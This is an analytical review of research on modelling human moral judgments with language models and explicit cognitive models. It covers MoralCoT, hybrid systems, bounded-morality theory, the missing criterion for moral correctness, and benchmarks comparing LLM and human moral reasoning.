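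MoralCoT didn't improve predictions of how many people would accept each exception. The average error in the predicted share stayed at 0.38, and cross-entropy worsened from 1.59 to 3.20. The prompt seems to have made the model more likely to answer "yes" without making its confidence reflect how much people disagreed.

The same three steps didn't help equally with all three rules, which bears directly on whether explicit reasoning helps on new kinds of case. F1 rose by almost 20 points on queues, but by less than 4 on cannonballing and less than 1 on property. These differences are uncertain because the sets are small and the model had less room to improve on property, where people usually said "no".

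Jin and colleagues also checked InstructGPT's answers to questions about the separate steps. It did fairly well at judging how much harm an act would cause, but its F1 score on the purpose of the rule was 36.6, below the 41.5 for random answers. When they asked the model to explain its verdicts, it sometimes upheld the ban on cannonballing even when there was no art class to disturb. The improvement therefore isn't strong evidence that the model followed the steps as a person would. The questions may have helped mainly by pointing to reasons for an exception.

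The test also had too few vignettes to set some aside for choosing the prompt, though several paraphrases gave similar results. InstructGPT is old, and current language models may answer the questions about purpose much better, or reach the verdict without help.

### Dividing the work between two models

MoralCoT uses a language model both to interpret a case and to make the final judgment. In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (2023), Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum instead use a language model to extract the morally relevant features from a story and a separate cognitive model to combine them into a predicted verdict. The researchers can inspect each feature and see how it affected the verdict.

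They reported beating the previous best on MoralExceptQA by 20 points in F1 and 18 points in accuracy, a much larger gain than MoralCoT's. This is encouraging, because older models of judgment relied on people to extract the features. But the test uses the same three rules, and psychologists had already identified the features that matter for them. A good score therefore shows that a language model can find those features in a story, but not whether the same list would work for other cases, such as the friend who never came to help with the move.

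Jiang and colleagues tried a different hybrid to correct Delphi's worst mistakes, such as excusing genocide for a good purpose. Their system collects several verdicts on the same act and removes those that conflict with the rest. For "mass genocide for the greater good", it paraphrases the phrase in several ways and splits it into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". Delphi then judges the phrase, the paraphrases and the parts. Another program infers likely causes and effects of the act, and the system uses these to apply ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including those against killing, causing pain and deceiving.

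The system then chooses which verdicts to keep by maximizing

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Each xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops the verdict. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the original phrase and its paraphrases, and 1 for verdicts on parts or verdicts from rules. For each conflicting pair of verdicts, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two, so resolving a conflict earns a point.

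Suppose Delphi judges the original phrase neutral but two paraphrases and the words "mass genocide" negative, and the rule against killing also gives a negative verdict. The neutral verdict conflicts with the other four. Keeping all five verdicts earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11 points. Dropping the neutral one earns 8 points for the remaining verdicts and 4 for the resolved conflicts, or 12 in total. The system therefore drops it and takes a majority vote of the rest, which is negative.

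This hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than plain Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the public website, but 2.0 points less accurate on ordinary items from the Norm Bank. If those differences hold elsewhere, the hybrid is more accurate overall only when more than about 35% of the cases are difficult. The 3.7-point gain may also be an overestimate. The researchers chose these queries partly because Delphi found them hard, so almost any different system had a chance to do better.

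Checking for contradictions can also make a model's judgments less like people's. The studies of framing and wording show that a person may approve of an act under one description and condemn it under another. Jiang and colleagues wanted to remove errors and prejudices, so a more consistent system suits their purpose, but a system meant to reproduce people's verdicts should keep the inconsistencies that people share.

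### Principles and intuitions

Jiang and colleagues trace their approach to John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and revises one or the other until they all fit together.

*Computational ethics* (2022), by Awad, Levine and colleagues, proposes a method for researchers who build moral AI systems and study human morality. In the "formalize" stage, researchers write principles as mathematics or code. In the "evaluate" stage, they compare the results with the judgments of experts and the public on a growing collection of cases, then revisit the principles. Awad and colleagues argue that matching past judgments may be enough when similar cases already exist, as with some decisions about kidneys. In a new emergency, such as an outbreak of an unknown disease that fills every hospital bed, there may be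 no similar judgments to match, so a system would need the principles and reasoning behind people's judgments.

They illustrate the cycle with an algorithm that gives kidneys to patients in better general health. An evaluation may show that this seemingly reasonable rule disadvantages poorer patients, because they tend to have more illnesses. The researchers would then adjust the algorithm and test it again.

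The proposal aims both to predict people's moral judgments and to build systems that make good ones, and these aims can conflict. If a principle fails to predict people's judgments, a psychologist should change the principle, because the judgments are the data. Reflective equilibrium also allows researchers to reject the judgments. For example, much of the public would have a driverless car spare the young over the old, while a German ethics commission ruled out using age at all. A system that followed the commission might be better, but it would predict the public's verdicts less well. Awad and colleagues also discuss a third aim, building systems around what the public would think without ignorance or bias.

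Computational ethics as a whole is a research plan, so it has no accuracy results. It builds on tested work, including the universalization experiments.

### Limited time and attention

One family of theories holds that people use shortcuts in moral reasoning because it takes time to work out what everyone could agree to or to trace the consequences of an act. In *resource-rational contractualism*, a theory from Levine, Nick Chater and others, the ideal judgment is one that everybody affected would accept after bargaining. People rarely have time to imagine the whole negotiation, so they approximate it with rules or quick estimates of who gains and who loses. This could explain why someone follows the rule about queues without thinking but starts to consider its purpose when a diabetic asks to go first.

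Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer a more formal account of what makes a moral problem demanding. They represent the people and other beings involved as points in a network, with lines between those who affect each other. *Breadth*, b, is the number of points plus the number of lines that someone keeps track of. *Depth*, H, is the number of steps ahead for which they work out the consequences. In a simple version of the model, someone with a mental budget of B can manage any combination for which

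αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

The first term is the effort needed to keep track of everybody, and the second is the effort needed to follow the consequences. When the available effort is large compared with the first term and p is 1, doubling the breadth roughly halves the possible depth.

The worked example is a social network with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or both the extremists and the connector. Sanctions reduce polarization immediately but cause resentment, which spreads through the connector to everybody else. The values below are negative because they measure harm, so a value closer to zero is better.

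| Steps considered | Sanction only the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead will sanction the connector, which is the worse choice in the long run. Too little breadth can cause the same mistake, because a moderator who treats the extremists and the connector as one group cannot sanction the extremists alone.

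Kanwal and colleagues reinterpret ethical theories as ways to divide limited thinking between breadth and depth. They describe utilitarianism as considering many people in moderate depth, and contractualism as considering a few people's objections in great depth. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree because one considers more people and the other thinks further ahead.

They also use the model to argue against training AI systems to imitate human verdicts. If those verdicts reflect limited time and attention, a system that copies them will copy the limits too. They would prefer systems whose moral reasoning broadens and deepens as computing power grows. But their calculations assume that the true value of each outcome is known. Designers who don't know these values would need a source for them, and people's judgments are an obvious one. The argument therefore gives a reason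 not to copy every verdict, but it doesn't show that designers can do without human judgments.

To predict people's judgments, a model has to capture the limits of their reasoning. A model that looks two steps ahead might match a busy moderator better than one that looks ten steps ahead. *Bounded Morality* doesn't test this, and its only results come from the invented social network. Testing it would be difficult because a researcher who could choose the breadth and depth of reasoning after seeing a verdict could explain almost any verdict. For a convincing test, researchers would need to measure or restrict breadth and depth beforehand, for instance by giving people less time or mentioning fewer of those affected, and then predict how the verdicts should change.

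### New cases of a familiar kind

The best evidence for explicit models comes from new cases whose structure the researchers already understood. Universalization predicts how judgments about the lake change with the number of interested people, and moral grammar predicts a difference between two trolley cases that look almost identical. A model fitted only to past verdicts could easily miss both effects, especially if its training data contained few such cases.

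The evidence doesn't yet cover cases whose structure nobody has worked out in advance. In the fishing story, the researchers tell participants how many people are interested and when the fish will die out. The story of the friend who broke her promise gives no such numbers, and the answer depends on how people describe what she did, which the formula can't determine. It would be bad if everyone felt free to break promises, but probably fine if everyone felt free to break one when their child was in the hospital.

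A complete model would also have to predict which kind of reasoning people will apply to a case. They may consider what would happen if everyone did the same in a case about fishing, the purpose of the rule in a case about a queue, and whether harm is a means or a side effect in a trolley case. In the experiments, the researchers chose the kind of reasoning when they designed the stories.

Language models could take over some of this work, and Kwon and colleagues' result suggests that dividing the task can help a lot. To find out whether the benefit extends beyond familiar rules, researchers would have to develop the explicit part on queues alone, leave it unchanged, and compare it with the plain language model on promises or gossip. MoralExceptQA comes closest to this test, and MoralCoT's gain there was mostly confined to queues.

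## What has a model captured when it matches people's verdicts?

If a model passed that test and predicted people's verdicts on promises and gossip as well as on queues, a hospital might want to use it in place of an ethics committee, much as a clinic could use Goldberg's equations in place of his clinicians. Goldberg could compare both the clinicians and their models with the patients' diagnoses, and the models were usually a little more accurate. Moral verdicts have no agreed criterion like a diagnosis, so researchers can show that a model is more consistent than the moral judge it imitates, but not that it is right more often.

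Greater consistency doesn't always bring greater accuracy. Suppose a judge's cases have correct answers and her settled view matches them 70% of the time. In a random 10% of cases, she is tired and gives the opposite of her settled view. She will be right 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), while a model that always gives her settled view will be right 70% of the time. But if her settled view is correct in only 40% of cases, she will be right 42% of the time and the model only 40%. Removing her lapses helps only if her settled view is right more than half the time, and nobody can check that without a criterion for correct answers. Similarly, a model of people's usual kidney choices wouldn't reverse itself as people sometimes do, but the data don't show whether the usual choice was the better one.

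*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that a medical ethicist trains on cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. The ethicist rates how strongly each possible response bears on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and picks the right response. The program finds a rule that fits all her verdicts and applies it to new cases. It needs one definite answer per training case, so it can't learn from two ethicists who disagree. A second ethicist could train another copy, but no later event would show which copy the hospital should use.

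Averaging the two ethicists' verdicts wouldn't supply a criterion either. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with some reference standard, such as crowd workers' answers. They object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so researchers have to combine conflicting verdicts, and different ways of combining them give different results. The combined verdicts can even contradict one another. Suppose three people agree that the friend who never came to help with the move did wrong only if she had really promised and had no good excuse:

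| | Did she really promise? | Did she lack a good excuse? | Did she do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for wrongdoing and denies that she did wrong. A model that matched the majority on all three questions would be perfectly accurate, but its answers would be inconsistent.

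Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases. Almost everybody would reject a model that excuses genocide, so such cases can rule a model out, but they can't show which of two models is better if both pass.

### Three views of the missing criterion

Philosophers who hold different views about the nature of morality would draw different conclusions from this.

Moral realists think some acts are right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes. For them, a criterion exists, but there is no agreed way to measure it, and people's verdicts are fallible evidence about it. A realist would therefore want independent grounds for trusting a judge before replacing her with a model. If she is always harsher on people with a certain accent, a model that reproduces her verdicts will be too.

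Constructivists think that moral truths are the outcome of a suitable procedure, such as agreement under fair conditions. They would judge a model against the verdict that the procedure would produce, which may differ from what people say today. A constructivist could accept a model that predicts this verdict, provided researchers had tested it on cases where people had actually gone through the procedure. Some would still object to replacing the procedure with a model because they think people should take part in such decisions themselves.

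A psychologist who wants only to describe people's judgments can evaluate a model by how closely it matches their verdicts. A model that is more consistent than the person it imitates is then a slightly worse imitation, because it leaves out that person's inconsistency. A close match gives the psychologist no reason to let the model make decisions.

Snoswell and colleagues propose asking whether a model is reasonable rather than whether it is correct. In their account, a reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. People who disagree about morality can still cooperate with such a judge because they can predict how it will respond to their reasons. This works only if a model's stated reasons determine its verdicts, which none of the 69 papers tested.

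### Predicting an answer and working it out

All but one of those papers evaluated verdicts, though about half also asked for justifications. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting people's moral verdicts is a different task from moral reasoning, and they illustrate the difference with arithmetic. Many people believe that division always makes numbers smaller, so some of them will say that 8 divided by ½ is 4. A system that perfectly predicts people's answers will output 4 for those people, while a calculator will output 16, so the system's accuracy doesn't show that it can divide.

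Psychologists want a model to reproduce people's mistakes. A calculator would be a useless model of how children learn division, because it never makes the errors that a teacher needs to understand. Likewise, a model of moral judgment should reproduce people's tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, whether or not that tendency is a bias.

The analogy is limited because we know which answers in arithmetic are mistakes, so a researcher could train a model on people's answers and then correct the wrong ones. In ethics, people disagree about which verdicts need correcting, so a modeller who tries to remove the errors has to take a side.

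Some errors count against a model whichever aim it serves. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models scored better than people on ethics datasets but made basic moral mistakes that people rarely make. Rewording a case could also reverse a model's verdict without changing the case's moral content. These errors are failures to predict people, so a psychologist should object to them as much as a philosopher would.

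*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) argues that a behavioral test is enough to establish that an AI system acts morally, whatever process produces its answers. Even on this view, the test would have to cover enough behavior, and choosing between "wrong" and "okay" for a short written case is a small part of what a moral judge does.

### Finding the relevant facts

Kilov and colleagues tested more of that work by asking six language models and 22 lay people five questions about each of several stories: which facts matter morally, how much each matters, why it matters, what to conclude, and what else one would need to know. Several hundred other people then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one on each question.

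The first experiment used 12 stories from published datasets, whose stories usually include few morally irrelevant details. For the second, the researchers took 12 new stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o edit them to remove morally loaded words. In an earlier version of the paper, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add that irrelevant details were deliberately included in the new stories. The second experiment also included responses from professional philosophers.

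The researchers used the logit formula to turn the raters' choices into scores, so each score can be converted back into a probability. The table shows how often raters would prefer a response over a lay person's on the first question (which facts matter). A dash means the difference from an even split could be due to chance.

| | Published stories | New, cluttered stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
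| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Philosophers | Not tested | – |

Four models did better than lay people on the published stories, but none did better on the new ones, and three did worse. On the new stories, Claude and Gemini were also worse than lay people at judging how much each fact matters. But no model differed clearly from lay people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions, and Gemini was better at noticing what information was missing. This is some evidence that models look better than they are on written cases because the relevant facts have already been selected for them.

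The drop may be due to the models' training rather than the irrelevant details, since the models may have seen the published stories but not the new ones in the second experiment. Testing them on the new stories with and without the irrelevant details would separate the two explanations. The researchers also used only the best human response to each story, which made the comparison harder for the models, but they did this in both experiments, so it can't easily explain the drop.

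The philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five questions. Either training in philosophy doesn't help people find the relevant facts in everyday stories, or the raters, who were also lay people, couldn't recognize a better response. On average, 73% of raters agreed on which response was better, which is only modestly above the 64% or so expected if eight or nine raters each chose at random.

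### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) replaces raters' overall preferences with lists of specific points. For 1,000 moral dilemmas, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote a total of 23,018 points that good reasoning should include or avoid. They gave each point a weight from 3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. A second expert reviewed each list, and a language model then checked which points a piece of reasoning satisfied. The score is

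score = weight of the points satisfied / total weight of all points

Scoring uses the absolute value of each weight, and reasoning earns the weight of a harmful point by avoiding it. Suppose the friend who missed the move asks what to do now, and the list has three points: noting that someone was counting on her (3), considering whether she had an emergency (2), and suggesting that she invent an excuse (−3). Reasoning that includes only the first point scores (3 + 3) / 8, or 75%. Saying nothing would score 3 / 8, or 38%, because it avoids suggesting an excuse. Harmful points are much rarer in the real lists, where saying nothing would earn about 10% of the total weight.

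The researchers scored the text that 14 models produced while thinking, or a summary of it where the company keeps the original private. On average, the models met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, 53% for identifying relevant considerations, and 48% for weighing considerations against one another. (The paper's text gives lower averages for all three, but its results for each model support these figures.) The harmlessness score is the least impressive because a model can earn much of it by leaving things out. Scores had almost no correlation with performance in mathematics or coding, and the largest model in a family was never the best by the main measure. The researchers suspect that smaller models gain from writing out more of their reasoning.

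These figures don't show whether the models reason worse than people, because no group of people did the same task under the same conditions. The nearest comparison comes from 30 dilemmas for which experts wrote high-quality reasoning of about 500 words. One group's work scored 0.53 and another group's, which argued for the opposite conclusions, scored 0.55, so the lists don't seem to favor one side. The scale may run from 0 to 1 or, as the paper's printed formula implies, from −1 to 1. The first group satisfied 53% of the weighted points if the scale starts at 0, and about 77% if it starts at −1.

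This ambiguity matters because the models' final answers score between those two figures. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) rescored 13 models' answers to the 500 public dilemmas and found an average score of 71%. They point out that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether that is better or worse than a person would score.

Zhu and Lazar, one of whom also worked on the study of cluttered stories, think *MoReBench* underestimates the models. They gave models the experts' task of writing the list of points for each of 100 dilemmas, and lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 84 to 89% of what was in the experts' lists. Zhu and Lazar also judged 44% of the experts' points to be more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After GPT-5.4 rewrote those points in more general terms, with another model checking its work, the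 average score rose from 71% to 89%.

The first result shows that models can produce most of the considerations that experts list, but it may be weak evidence about their reasoning. Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, captured 86% of the experts' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 54%. A task on which such different models do equally well may mainly reward listing common considerations. The second result is hard to interpret because making points more general also makes them easier to satisfy. The *MoReBench* experts also wrote some deliberately poor reasoning, and scoring it against the rewritten points would show whether good reasoning still scores higher than bad.

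Both the original and rewritten lists measure agreement with experts about what good reasoning should contain. A model could satisfy every point and still mispredict ordinary people's verdicts, because those people may never consider many of the points.

### Preferring the machine's answer

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tested whether people prefer moral explanations written by a person or by GPT-4. They asked 68 university students to explain why ten acts were or weren't wrong, and selected the best explanation for each act. GPT-4 explained the same acts in at most 600 characters. Then 286 American adults compared the explanations without knowing that any came from a computer, and rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

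The researchers then told people that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked which one. People guessed correctly more often than chance, so GPT-4 failed to imitate the students, possibly because its explanations seemed better than theirs. In one pair, a man who wants money for drugs holds a passerby at gunpoint. The student and GPT-4 both called this wrong, but for different reasons. The student stressed that the gunman hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 referred to the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy.

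Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they first found that people rated a GPT model's explanations as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than lay people's. They then compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. The 900 raters preferred GPT-4o's advice on nearly every measure, with no clear difference in nuance.

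Part of the preference may be about style. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues gives this explanation in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. To reduce the effect of style, the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing before asking for its advice.

Even with style held constant, a preference wouldn't show that a model reproduces human judgment. If the model's explanations were just like students', raters would choose them about half the time, so a reliable preference in either direction is evidence of a difference. People can also admire advice that they would never have given.

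Raters preferred GPT-4o's advice to a professional ethicist's, but its moral ratings often matched those of ordinary people poorly. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of moral ratings by GPT-4o and an older model with those of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of 60 situations.

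### Choosing a target

A modeller therefore has to decide what the model should match. One option is people's actual verdicts, including their biases and inconsistencies. This requires verdicts from many people who represent the population of interest, on cases not chosen for their clarity. Some people should judge the same cases twice so researchers can estimate the ceiling. The data should record how opinion split on each case. To predict individuals, the modeller also needs each person's earlier verdicts on similar cases.

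A second option is the verdicts that people would reach after reflection, which matter more to constructivists and in much of computational ethics. A model of first reactions can't be assumed to predict these. If 20% of yes/no verdicts change on reflection, a model that predicts every first verdict perfectly will match only 80% of the later ones. Researchers would need to record verdicts before and after people have had more time, learned more facts and heard objections from both sides. A control group should answer twice without these steps, because some verdicts will change by chance. Researchers would also have to specify what counts as reflection. A persuasive interviewer might change many minds without improving anyone's judgment, so the results should hold across different interviewers and arguments.

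The third option is to match people's reasons. Asking for reasons isn't enough, since the faculty members who wrote down how they set salaries described their own decisions less well than fitted equations did. Researchers could first ask people which facts in a story matter, without suggesting any, and then change those facts one at a time. If someone says the friend did wrong because she gave no warning, the next version can have her call the day before. If the verdict stays the same, the lack of warning probably wasn't the deciding reason. A model would match this person's reasons to the extent that the same changes moved its verdicts in the same way. With ten such facts, changing each one separately takes ten extra versions, but covering every combination takes 1,024 in all, so researchers would have to choose in advance which combinations to test.
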